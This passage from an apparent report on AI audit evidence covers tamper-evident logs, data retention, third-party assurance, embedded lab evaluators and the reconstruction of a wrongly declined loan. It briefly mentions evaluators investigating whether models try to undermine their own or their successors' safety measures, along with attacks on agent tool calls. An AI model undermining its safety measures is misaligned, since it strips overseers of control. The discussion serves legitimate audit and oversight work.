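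Publishing the hashes for 100,000 events would cost an estimated $6,885 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, but $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. For the lender's 8.76 million events a year, the cost would be about $600,000 on Ethereum or $200 on the cheaper network. Publishing one checkpoint a day on Ethereum would cost about $2,500 a year. These estimates assume fixed fees and exchange rates, but both fluctuate.

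The main argument for a blockchain is that two parties in a dispute need not have agreed beforehand on whom to trust, as they must with a timestamping authority or an ordinary public log. This could matter if agents from two companies in different countries harmed a customer and neither company accepted the other's choice of service. But the parties must still know which blockchain account belongs to the lender, and they need the lender to produce the underlying records. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge both points, but they did not test their system against timestamps or a public log.

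For the loan case, the simpler checkpoints are better. The applicant, the lender and the regulator are all subject to EU law, which already recognises qualified timestamps, and copies of the root held by the auditor and the bureau would expose a second version of the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have agreed on an auditor. The lender also avoids depending on a network it does not control. If it later deals with partners who trust none of these parties, it can publish the same 32 bytes on a blockchain without redesigning its log.

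### Hardware attestation

Checkpoints don't show whether the lender ran the recording software it claims to have run. Some processors support hardware attestation, in which a protected area of the processor hashes the program loaded into it and signs the hash with a key built into the chip. An auditor can compare the signed hash with that of a published version of the gateway to check whether the lender had removed the logging code. HANSARD also keeps the recorders' signing keys in such an area, so that an administrator cannot simply copy them.

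On this point, the auditor now has to trust the chip maker and the published code instead of the lender. A stolen attestation key would undermine the check. Even unmodified code records only the traffic that reaches it, and it would log a misread income the same way as a correct one.

### How long to keep the records

The AI Act requires the lender to keep the events for at least six months, so it could delete them on 14 September 2028, a month before the complaint. If it did, its daily checkpoints would prove only that some records had once existed.

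The time limit for legal claims is a better starting point, although it varies by country and type of claim. In Germany, for example, the standard limit is three years from the end of the year in which the claim arose and the claimant learned of it. An applicant who learned of the grounds in 2028 could file a claim about this decline as late as 31 December 2031. The lender might keep the contents of all its 2028 decisions until 31 March 2032, to leave time for the court to deliver claims filed on the last day.

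Data protection law, by contrast, limits how long organisations can keep personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, advises organisations in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) to consider each piece of data separately and erase it once its purpose has ended and any legal retention period has passed. One example in the guidelines is the anti-money-laundering rule that firms keep identification and transaction data for at least five years after a business relationship ends. That rule might justify keeping a borrower's identity documents for longer, but not an agent's prompts.

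The lender could set its periods as follows:

| Record | Reason to keep it | Possible period for 2028 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Payslip, credit file, prompts, replies and officer's review | Reconstructing a contested decision | Until 31 March 2032 |
| Event records without that content | Showing the order of events, the releases and the permissions | Until 31 March 2032 |
| Scoring models and release manifests | Rerunning a decision | Until the records of the last decision they produced expire |
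| Detailed fault logs | Repairing software | 60 days, unless an incident is open |
| Daily roots, signatures and timestamps | Checking the other records | At least as long as any record they cover |

When a complaint arrives, the lender has to suspend the normal retention schedule with a litigation hold, which is an instruction to keep everything relevant to a dispute until it ends. The hold has to cover the encryption keys, the archived model and the release manifest as well as the 12 events, because automatically deleting any of them could make the rest useless. The lender should also ask the model supplier and the bureau to preserve their records. If the applicant alleges discrimination, the hold must also cover comparable applications.

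The sensitivity of the records affects these choices far more than the cost of storage, which is small. At 20 KB an event, excluding payslip images and full credit files, the lender stores about 175 GB a year, less than an ordinary laptop can hold. But by the end of 2031 it would hold income and credit details from almost three million applications. A thief could use them for fraud, and a curious employee could look up a neighbour.

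### Erasing personal data without breaking the chain

If the payslip formed part of an event record, deleting it would change the record and break the chain. The lender's event records avoid this because they only point to the content, which sits in separate storage. The lender can build on that separation as follows:

1. Software creates a random encryption key for each application and a long random value, called a salt, for each document.
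2. It encrypts the payslip, credit file, prompts and replies, and puts them in storage that allows deletion. It keeps the keys and salts in another restricted store.
3. It hashes each document together with its salt and writes only this salted hash into the event record.
4. The hash chain and the Merkle tree cover the event record.

To check a payslip, an investigator decrypts it, hashes it with its salt and compares the result with the event record. To erase the payslip, the lender destroys the document, its salt, its key and any backups of them, and logs the deletion as a new event. The chain still passes its check because the old event record has not changed.

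The salt is necessary because short pieces of information are easy to guess. There are only about a million possible monthly incomes between zero and €10,000, counted to the cent. A computer could hash them all in seconds and find the one that matches an unsalted hash. If a long random salt is added to the income before hashing, nobody can test guesses without knowing the salt.

An alternative is to put the encrypted content in the append-only log and destroy only the key. *aiAuthZ* instead clears the encrypted content from old records, and its chain remains valid because the hashes cover fingerprints of the content. Clearing the content is safer because encrypted content left in the log could become readable if someone broke the encryption years later.

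The way keys are generated also affects whether one record can be erased on its own. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, the software derives each event's key from one key for the whole batch. An operator can give an auditor the keys to three events and keep the others secret, but deleting one event's key does not erase its data, because the software can derive the key again. If the lender uses a separate random key for each application, it can erase one person's data by deleting that key, without affecting anyone else's.

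Under the GDPR, the lender can refuse a request to erase personal data while it needs the data to meet a legal duty or to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. If the applicant asked for erasure in the fifth month, the lender might lawfully keep the file, but it would have to justify keeping each type of data.

The remaining doubt is whether what stays in the chain still counts as personal data. According to the EDPB, encrypted personal data is still personal data, and so is a salted hash while the original exists. Once the lender deletes the salt, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original, provided the salt was strong, nobody leaked it and the hash function remains secure. The EDPB's *Use of blockchains* (2025), a plain-language summary of the earlier draft, omits these conditions and states that the remaining proof cannot identify anyone. The guidelines cover blockchains,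 and parts of them do not apply to a blockchain that a single organisation controls, so they are only an indirect guide to the lender's log.

*EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, criticises the final text for not explaining when hashing or encryption makes data anonymous. Separate draft guidelines on anonymisation may help. They allow the same data to be personal for one holder and anonymous for another, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). A daily root might then be anonymous for the timestamping authority even if the lender could still connect it to applicants. The consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), so the lender cannot yet treat this as settled.

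The event records also contain application numbers, times and officers' identifiers, which are personal data for as long as the lender can link them to someone. It is therefore more cautious to delete the event records too when their retention period ends. Daily Merkle trees allow this because the lender can delete a whole day's records and keep only the 32-byte root, leaving the sequence of roots intact. If one case from that day is still in dispute, the lender can keep its 12 event records with their proofs, which take up less than 6 KB, and delete the other 23,988 records.

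## What a third-party report proves and what only runtime records can show

The 12 event records and their proofs concern one applicant. A company facing a complaint may be tempted to send a third-party report instead, which covers a whole organisation or system. For example, the lender might send the applicant a clean audit report on its model supplier and a certificate for its own AI management. Both may be genuine even though neither auditor saw the applicant's file.

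### Accountants' reports

A SOC 2 report contains an accounting firm's opinion on a service company's controls. The AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, publishes the criteria in five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory, so the supplier can leave out processing integrity, the category most relevant to the loan dispute. It includes whether a system processes data completely and accurately.

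A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. The supplier could introduce a control on Monday and have it in a Type 1 report on Tuesday, before anyone had used it. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually between three and 12 months. The auditor interviews staff, inspects documents and tests samples, and the report lists each test with its result. It might record that the auditor selected 25 software changes and found an approval for each. That gives the lender reason to believe the supplier controls its changes, but it does not identify the model version that read a payslip on 14 March 2028.

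A supplier can exclude a subcontractor, such as the company that runs its data centre, from the report. The report also lists controls that customers must operate themselves, such as protecting their access keys. An auditor may give a clean opinion even though some tests failed, if other controls made up for the failures, so the opinion page alone does not show whether every test passed.

ISAE 3000 is an international standard for assurance on almost anything except historical financial statements. The lender could commission a report on whether officers reviewed every decline in 2028, judged against written criteria. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the practitioner does enough work to state that the lender's claim is correct in all material respects. In a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner does less work and concludes only that nothing came to their attention to suggest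 the claim was wrong. Both levels address only material errors, so one skipped review among about 219,000 proposed declines a year (600 a day) would hardly affect the opinion, even if that omission decided the applicant's dispute.

Accountants are also developing products specifically for AI. In *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, Bramwell (2026) reports that the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company have launched a certification for AI systems and agents. They describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk involved.

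### Certificates, conformity and evaluations

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate confirms that an organisation's AI management system meets the standard. The certifier reviews the documents, then checks how the organisation works in practice. It returns at least once a year for a shorter audit, and the organisation must renew the certificate every three years. The certificate may cover only one product or office, and the organisation may have left out some controls and given reasons for doing so.

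ISO does not certify anyone. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers, including the AI knowledge their auditors need and how to calculate the length of an audit. It builds on a general standard that bars certifiers from approving management systems on which they have recently advised. National accreditation bodies check certifiers against these rules. A certificate from an unaccredited firm can look much like one from an accredited firm, so the lender should look up the certifier's accreditation as well as the certificate.

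EU conformity assessment covers a high-risk AI system and its provider's quality management before launch. For credit scoring, the provider does the assessment itself, signs a declaration and adds the CE marking. The marking on the lender's scoring system is therefore the lender's own statement, not third-party evidence. An outside "notified body" is involved for some biometric systems and for AI in certain regulated products. Neither kind of assessment covers individual decisions made after launch.

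Third-party evaluators usually report on a model's abilities or its developer's safety measures. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm, or add evidence for, claims about critical safety capabilities and mitigations.

| Evidence | Object examined | Period | Method | Common exclusions | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
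| SOC 2 Type 1 | Design of a service company's controls | One date | Interviews and documents | Whether the controls worked; some subcontractors | The company examined |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Design and operation of those controls | Usually 3 to 12 months | The same, plus tests of samples | Categories the company left out; some subcontractors | The company examined |
| ISAE 3000 report | Whatever the engagement defines | A date or period set in the engagement | Depends on the level of assurance | Matters outside the criteria; immaterial errors | Usually the company examined |
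| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | AI management system | Three years, with yearly audits | Documents, interviews and samples | Units outside the scope; accuracy of individual outputs | The certified organisation |
| EU conformity assessment | High-risk system and its provider's quality management | Before launch, and again after a substantial modification | The provider's own check, or a notified body's | Individual decisions after launch | The provider |
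| Evaluator's report | A model or its developer's safety measures | The weeks or months of the work | Tests, interviews and internal data | Subjects outside the agreed scope; redacted evidence | The developer, donors or the evaluator |

### When the examined company pays

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. Lenient auditors can lose their licence and reputation, but a customer who receives the report usually cannot tell how carefully the auditor worked.

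Allegations against Delve, a US start-up that automates compliance work, concern this problem. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that an anonymous whistleblower accused the company of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and for ISO 27001, an information security standard. The whistleblower also alleged that Delve sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without real scrutiny. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, an investigation based on a leaked spreadsheet alleged that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, including their grammatical errors.

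Delve denies the claims. It said that it does not issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence was standard templates. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported in April that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator had quietly dropped the company.

Honest auditors also reuse text, so similar wording across reports does not prove that nobody tested the controls. Former customers say they found the repetition by comparing notes, and a customer with only one report could not have noticed it. IANS Research warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may face liability themselves.

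### What 25 clean cases prove

Even a careful auditor can examine only some of the cases. Suppose the auditor selects 25 declined applications at random and finds that an officer reviewed every one. If officers skip a share p of all reviews, the chance of drawing 25 clean cases is (1 − p)^25. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^25 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.113

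The clean sample is therefore compatible with a fault rate of up to about 11 per cent. Among 219,000 proposed declines a year, that would be nearly 25,000 skipped reviews. Lower fault rates often go unnoticed:

| True share of skipped reviews | Chance that 25 random cases are all clean |
|---|---|
| 1% | 78% |
| 2% | 60% |
| 5% | 28% |
| 11% | 5% |

The auditor would need 299 clean cases to bring the upper limit down to 1 per cent, and 2,995 to bring it down to 0.1 per cent. These figures assume that the auditor recognises every fault. If the auditor only looks for an approval with a name and a time, the decline that the officer confirmed after four seconds will pass, and checking more cases won't reveal the fault.

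Auditors can test the lender's software as well as sample cases. If the software blocks a decline letter until an officer has approved it, the auditor can inspect that rule and try to bypass it. If the rule holds, and nobody changed the software during the period, the test may be stronger evidence than 25 clean cases, though it still shows only whether an approval exists.

The sample provides no direct evidence about the contested decline. The chance that it included this applicant is 25 in 219,000, or about one in 8,800. The lender also cannot simply apply the overall fault rate to this case, because people who complain are not a random group. Suppose officers skip 1 per cent of reviews, and the applicants affected are five times as likely to complain as the rest. Skipped reviews would then account for about 5 per cent of complaints. The lender can avoid this guesswork by opening the record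 of the officer's review.

### What one complete log leaves open

If the record shows that the officer opened the payslip, read it for six minutes and confirmed the decline, then we know a review took place, but not whether the review is a good safeguard. The lender may have trained officers to ignore overtime pay, or its managers may discourage them from overturning the score. An auditor could discover this from training materials, interviews and a comparison of many cases, but the trace of one application would look normal.

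Similarly, a log can prove that the lender correctly applied its minimum score of 620 to someone who scored 610, but you would need repayment data from thousands of borrowers to judge whether 620 is a sensible limit.

Even with an intact hash chain, a log also doesn't prove that the software that wrote it works correctly. An auditor can inspect the gateway's code, check who can switch logging off, and send test applications through the system to see whether all 12 events appear. The lender could commission an ISAE 3000 report on its logging for all of 2028. That report and the applicant's trace together would be much stronger evidence than either alone.

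### Assessing a whole system

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for assessing both an organisation's procedures and a system's results, whereas many AI assessments examine only one of these. An outside assessor interviews leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and members of affected communities. The questions cover the system's life from the decision to build it through to monitoring. The assessor also collects the data, code, models and documents.

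For each topic, the assessor grades the process and the outcome separately as "Lagging", "Basic", "Intermediate" or "Industry-Leading". At the lender, human review might earn a high grade for process because the written procedure is thorough, but a low grade for outcome because officers never correct a wrong income. The system then receives one of four overall grades, one of which means that the assessor had too little access to reach a judgement. This prevents a company from using missing evidence to pass.

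The Carnegie Mellon researchers tried the method on two systems. They interviewed four employees about a tool that labelled business documents at a large private firm, and seven people about a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency. At the private firm, leaders had pushed for an AI project with little evidence that it was feasible, and the developers had not properly consulted the intended users. One designer described the project as "building something that no one was asking for", and the firm never deployed the tool.

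Six experts in assurance, auditing or governance also gave their views after a 10-minute presentation. Most found the method comprehensive and expected it to be usable. One found it too general, and another could not imagine any employer submitting to third-party assurance.

These tests support the interview method much more than the rest of the design. Kim and colleagues collected no data, performance results or documentation from either system, so they did not test how well an assessor could grade outcomes. Both assessments were retrospective, and the private firm had already shut down its tool. The researchers found the experts through their own contacts and referrals, and some of the funding came from a centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance. They call their evidence exploratory and do not claim to have shown that the method improves AI systems.

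The pilots also illustrate how quickly people forget. Both teams had changed, and one participant said their memory of earlier stages "felt a little messy". A loan officer who handles 200 cases a day will remember even less about one of them seven months later.

### The case for continuous assurance

A report can become outdated soon after the auditor signs it. In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) argue that this is a particular problem for AI agents, which change quickly and may exist for only a few seconds. They propose a score that software updates continuously, much as security teams already monitor the state of their networks.

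The organisation starts with a claim, such as "our assistant protects customer data", and divides it into objectives and risks. Each risk has one or more tests that return success or failure. Software calculates the success rate of each test, combines the rates using weights the organisation has chosen, and compares the result with a threshold at every level. The final score appears as green, amber or red.

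The worked example is an invented Australian firm with 2,000 staff that uses Microsoft 365 Copilot. Four tests of data protection give a combined score of 85 per cent. Three tests of how people interact with the system give 77 per cent, which is below the required 80, partly because an automated attack succeeded in three of 10 attempts. The overall score is:

0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 77 = 81.8

The board's threshold is 80, so the result is "Green with Exceptions". If all the other scores stayed the same, the attack could succeed in 39 of 100 attempts and the firm would still be rated green. Lupo and colleagues acknowledge that averages can hide local failures, but say that every failed part produces a visible exception. That helps only if someone reads the exceptions, and a board that oversees hundreds of systems may look only at the colours.

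The logging test in the example has the same problem. It is supposed to verify that the audit log captures every interaction, and it scores 95 per cent. If that means one interaction in 20 left no record, the gap lowers the overall score by just 0.6 points, but nobody could later work out what happened in those interactions.

An alternative is to base the overall result on the weakest part. *Risk-Based AI Assurance Framework* (2026) limits a system's readiness to the lower of two scores, one for traceability and one for explainability. Applying the same principle to the two parts of the Australian example would give 77 per cent and a failure. But the framework then multiplies the lower score by a measure of risk, so, oddly, a riskier system with the same evidence gets a higher final score.

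The continuous score also depends on the accuracy of its inputs. If a broken monitor keeps reporting success, the score still looks good. Lupo and colleagues treat the reliability of the tests as a separate task for the organisation, which is reasonable, but someone still has to audit the tests.

Their comparison with other methods also calls for caution. They narrowed 20,973 search results to 13 audit and assurance frameworks and found that, unlike their own, none supported continuous assurance across governance, operations and auditing. But they designed the scale and did the scoring themselves, which they list as a possible source of bias. NIST's AI framework scored zero for auditing because it contains no executable audit method, though it was never meant to provide one.

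The argument for frequent checks is more convincing than the scoring. The lender's daily payslip test could reveal a change in the language model that an annual audit might miss for months. But an investigator would still need the payslip and the model's reply to find out whether this applicant's figure was wrong.

### Evaluators with inside access

Some evaluators now work inside AI companies, where they can examine internal records. The public still receives only their reports, so this arrangement falls between ordinary assurance and direct access to runtime evidence.

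On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. The company said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can examine the confidential material and publish their reasoning and conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto its publications. Anthropic can, however, require redactions.

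METR's first reports under this arrangement appeared on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company's own report might have left out the second finding.

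According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know METR's conclusions and roughly what is missing, but they cannot check how the redacted evidence supports the conclusions.

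OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, introduced Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. They work within agreed scopes and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safety measures. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

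Apollo Research secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Without such an explanation, a reader could mistake a subject the evaluators were not allowed to examine for one in which they found no problem.

The argument for inside access is that many problems arise before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version cannot detect harm done while the company was still using the model internally, and that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. Both points are sound, though Apollo Research does this kind of work and so has an interest in the conclusion.

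None of these evaluators will check how a model reads payslips, but the lender could use a similar arrangement in a dispute. If the supplier refuses to release its call records because they contain trade secrets, both sides could appoint an independent expert to inspect them on the supplier's premises. The expert would report which model version and filters handled the payslip, and what the supplier had withheld.

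### Getting evidence from the supplier

Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, observes that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Companies that connect their software to an AI service often log the inputs and outputs but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents, configuration or later processing.

The lender can fill some of those gaps with its own event records, but only the supplier knows which internal version handled a request and whether a filter changed anything. The supplier may not want to release these details because of trade secrets, other customers' privacy or the cost of searching its logs. A SOC 2 report is easier to provide because the supplier can give the same report to every customer.

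The lender therefore needs to turn its earlier list of contract requests into precise duties with deadlines. A promise of "reasonable cooperation" would leave the parties arguing about what it means while the logs expire. The periods below are examples:

| Subject | Possible term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Log access | Within 10 working days of receiving a reply's reference number, the supplier provides the time, internal model version, settings and filter actions for that call | Gives the lender a record that it did not write |
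| Retention | The supplier keeps these details, with hashes of the request and reply, for four years | Covers the lender's own retention period without leaving payslips on the supplier's systems |
| Preservation | The supplier stops deleting specified records within two working days of a dispute notice | Prevents automatic deletion during a complaint |
| Notice of changes | The supplier gives 30 days' notice of planned changes to weights, filters or routing, and reports emergency changes within 24 hours | Gives the lender time to test, and dates for a later investigation |
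| Incidents | The supplier reports any fault that may have affected outputs within 48 hours, and then lists the affected calls | Lets the lender find and recheck the right applications |
| Expert help | The supplier makes available an engineer who can explain its records to a regulator or court, at an agreed rate | Avoids records that nobody outside the supplier can interpret |
| Subcontractors | The supplier obtains the same rights from any company that hosts the model | Closes the gap left by an excluded subcontractor |
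| End of contract | These duties continue until the retention period ends | Protects the lender if it changes supplier |

The lender should test these rights before it needs them. It could request the records of 20 randomly chosen calls each year and compare them with its own. If the supplier takes six weeks or cannot find three of the records, the lender will learn this while no applicant is waiting for an answer.

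A large supplier may refuse most of these terms. A bank has a stronger position, because the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires its contracts with technology suppliers to include help with incidents, free or at a price set in advance. For services that support critical or important functions, the contracts must also include rights of access, inspection and audit. A non-bank lender would have to check whether that law applies to it. If the lender cannot get the terms it needs, it can choose another supplier or run an open model on its own computers, where it controls the logs.

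### Which evidence answers which question

| Question | Evidence that can answer it | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Did an officer review this decline? | The record of the officer's review | A Type 2 report stating that officers review declines |
| Which model version read the payslip? | The lender's record of the call, confirmed by the supplier's | The product name or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
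| Was the income figure correct? | The original payslip, compared with the model's input and reply | A low average error rate |
| Do officers normally review declines? | A Type 2 or ISAE 3000 report for the right period, or an analysis of all the traces | The trace of one application |
| Does the review catch mistakes? | Tests with known errors, and officers' corrections over many cases | A record that an officer clicked "approve" |
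| Did the supplier control changes to its systems? | A Type 2 report covering the date, together with change notices | A Type 1 report from an earlier date |
| Is the log complete and honest? | An outside examination of the logging software, and records held by the bureau and the supplier | An intact hash chain |
| Does the lender manage AI in an organised way? | An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate with its scope and list of controls | One well-documented decision |
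| Would a different income have changed the score? | The stored inputs and the archived scoring model | Any audit report or certificate |

### How to read a supplier's report

Suppose the lender receives a SOC 2 report from its model supplier. It can check the report in this order:

1. Get the full report. A logo, a summary or a letter from the sales team omits the tests and their results.
2. Confirm who signed it. The lender should look up the accounting firm's licence and contact the firm directly if anything seems unusual. For an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it should check the certifier's accreditation instead.
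3. Find the service. The report may cover the supplier's chat product but not the interface through which the lender sends payslips.
4. Compare the dates. If the report runs from 1 October 2026 to 30 September 2027, it does not cover a decision made on 14 March 2028. The supplier may offer a "bridge letter" for the months since, but that is its own statement, and no auditor has tested it.
5. Check the categories. If the report covers only security, the auditor did not assess whether the service processed data accurately.
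6. List the excluded subcontractors and ask for their reports. If another company hosts the model, the most relevant controls may be there.
7. Read the controls that the supplier expects from its customers, and assign each one to someone at the lender.
8. Read every failed test, along with the sample size and the supplier's response. Two failures in 25 approvals of software changes matter more to the lender than a late training course.
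9. Write down what the report cannot answer about the decision in question, and request those records from the supplier by reference number before its retention period ends.

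## Testing the records by reconstructing one decision

The lender can test its records by trying to use them to explain one decision. The declined loan is a hard test because seven months have passed and one of the 12 event records is missing.

### Five conditions for an audit

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues start from the verdict an auditor should be able to give on an AI agent's action. The verdict covers what the agent did, in what context, whether it complied with a stated rule, who was responsible, and what protects the record from later changes. Each of these five parts depends on a condition, and each condition has two measures.

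| Condition | Measures | Result for the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Share of relevant actions that appear in the record; share of the necessary fields that survive for each recorded action | 11 of 12 actions (92%), with all their fields |
| Context | Share of phases that the record covers; amount of activity in the phases it misses | 5 of 6 phases (83%); one event missing |
| Checkable rules | Share of rules that the record can decide; time from a violation until the record reveals it | 4 of 5 rules (80%) |
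| Responsibility | Share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started them; average length of the recovered chains | 10 of 12 actions (83%) |
| Integrity | Protection on a scale of 0 (none), 1 (append-only), 2 (hash chain) and 3 (signed); time needed to check it | Level 3 |

The six phases are intake, reading the payslip, fetching the credit file, scoring, review and the letter. The record of the officer's review is missing, which breaks two chains of responsibility because the letter went out on the authority of the officer's decision.

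An organisation sets thresholds for seven of the ten measures, and a case is auditable only if it meets all seven. The other three (time to detection, chain length and checking time) describe how good the audit is or how much effort it takes. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on where to set the thresholds. The highest level on their integrity scale is signatures, so the lender should separately require a checkpoint held by an outsider.

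The 92 per cent figure is uncertain because it divides by the 12 events the lender expected, while the formal definition divides by the actions that took place. Nobody knows whether the review took place. If no officer reviewed the case, there were only 11 actions and the log contains all of them, so coverage would be 100 per cent even though the lender had broken its most important rule. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity for phases and suggest recording when each phase starts and ends.

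Their main formal result explains why high coverage may not help. Every rule has a set of required fields. If one of those fields is missing from every record that could help decide the rule, the answer is "undecidable" rather than "comply" or "violate". The proof takes only a few lines, since a decision needs all the required fields. For the review rule, the lender needs the officer's identity, decision and time of review. All three were in the missing record, and recording more events about the payslip would not replace them.

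The result depends on listing the required fields correctly. The letter went out about six hours after the software proposed the decline. If it had gone out one second after, no officer could have reviewed the case in between, and the lender could have proved a violation without the missing record.

### The evidence behind the framework

Nian and colleagues support their argument with three studies. In the first, a scanner called Agent Audit searched the code of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, without running it. It reported 617 security findings and classed 269 of them as critical. About 64 per cent concerned tools that accept unchecked input from a language model.

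These findings measure the projects' security, not whether anyone could audit them. The researchers argue that a tool with unchecked input cannot produce trustworthy records, but a tool can have that flaw and still log every call. The 617 findings are also not all confirmed faults, and some may be false alarms. When a later version of the scanner examined OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, it flagged 680 items, and automatic sorting dismissed 615 as likely false positives. Most of those reflected OpenClaw's deliberate trust in its plug-ins, so the false-positive rate may not apply to the six projects.

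The second study tested Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 per cent of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model usually takes between one and 30 seconds to reply, so nobody would notice the delay. Aegis blocked all 48 prepared attacks, but this is weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who adapts. It also wrongly stopped 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, it would block 24 of the lender's legitimate credit file requests a day until someone released them. Aegis also records who made a call more reliably than who originally delegated the task.

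In the third study, *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined what an auditor can recover when the logs are gone. In their method, each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words. An auditor who holds the keys slides a window along the final text, scores each stretch against every key and looks for points where the best match changes. In groups of four to six agents, the method assigned between 82 and 87 per cent of tokens to the right agent. In a harder test on transcripts stripped of agents' names, agent-level attribution was right only 22 to 24 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 4 per cent for other methods.

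The lender could not use this method to recover the review. It works only if someone installs it beforehand, and it needs access to the model's word probabilities as the model writes. It also identifies who or what wrote a text, but an officer's click on "decline" leaves no text to analyse.

All three tools come from the same research group, and nobody has yet used them together to audit one system from start to finish. The studies also leave out commercial systems and rules that require judgement, such as a rule against revealing too much in an email. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey by other researchers, supports the concern about integrity. It found that protection against later changes was the least developed attribute in the work it reviewed.

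### Reconstructing the declined loan

In October 2028, the lender gives the case to an investigator who did not build the system. The investigator searches every program for application A-48213 and finds 11 events. The investigator compares them with a list of the expected event types and finds that the officer's review (event 11) is missing. The officer's program has no separate copy of it.

The log's checkpoint for 14 March matches the credit bureau's copy, and the sequence numbers have no gaps, so nobody has removed a record since that night. The review record either never reached the log or disappeared before the checkpoint.

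The first fault is that the manifest for `payslip-31` lists the model version `reader-5-1104`, but the reply in event 4 came from `reader-5-0120`. Older traces show that the newer version first appeared on 12 March, two days before the decline. The lender's software had requested `reader-5`, a name that the supplier can point to a newer version.

Next, the investigator retrieves the stored inputs and checks their hashes. The uploaded payslip and the converted image that the model received both show a monthly income of €4,100, but the model's full reply gives €1,400. The conversion was correct and the lender's code extracted the figure that the model wrote, so the error arose inside the supplier's service.

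The surviving events show how the error reached the applicant:

| Event | Time | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | From 09:26:12 | The application arrives, and software prepares the payslip and the guide passages correctly |
| 4 | 09:26:41 | The model reads €4,100 as €1,400 |
| 5 | 09:26:45 | The income check passes, because €1,400 is a possible income |
| 6–8 | From 09:26:47 | The agent fetches the right person's credit file |
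| 9–10 | 09:26:54 | The applicant scores 574, below the minimum of 620, and software proposes a decline |
| 11 | – | No record |
| 12 | 15:40:08 | Software sends the decline letter |

The letter's record lists event 11 as its cause. The letter software writes the same reference on every decline, whether or not a review record has arrived, so the reference doesn't show that a review took place.

The investigator also reruns the archived scoring model, which returns 574 again with €1,400 and 651 with €4,100. At 651, the software would not have proposed a decline.

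Checking the lender's five rules gives three different kinds of answer:

| Rule | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may fetch a credit file only for an open application | Complied | Events 1, 7 and 8 concern the same applicant |
| Only an approved release may read payslips | Violated | The model version was not the one in the manifest |
| Software must stop an income outside the permitted range | Complied | €1,400 is within the range |
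| A score below 620 must lead to a proposed decline | Complied | The score was 574 |
| An officer must review every decline before the letter goes out | Undecidable | Event 11 is missing |

The income check followed its rule but accepted a wrong figure, so a case can pass most of its rules and still end in the wrong decision.

Several people and organisations share responsibility. The supplier changed the version behind `reader-5`. An engineer at the lender had chosen that name even though it could point to different versions over time, and the manager who approved `payslip-31` had not required software to reject other versions. The head of lending operations ran a process that could send a decline letter without a review record. The investigator cannot say whether an officer was at fault, so blaming whoever was on duty would be a guess. The lender made the decision and has to answer to the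 applicant for it.

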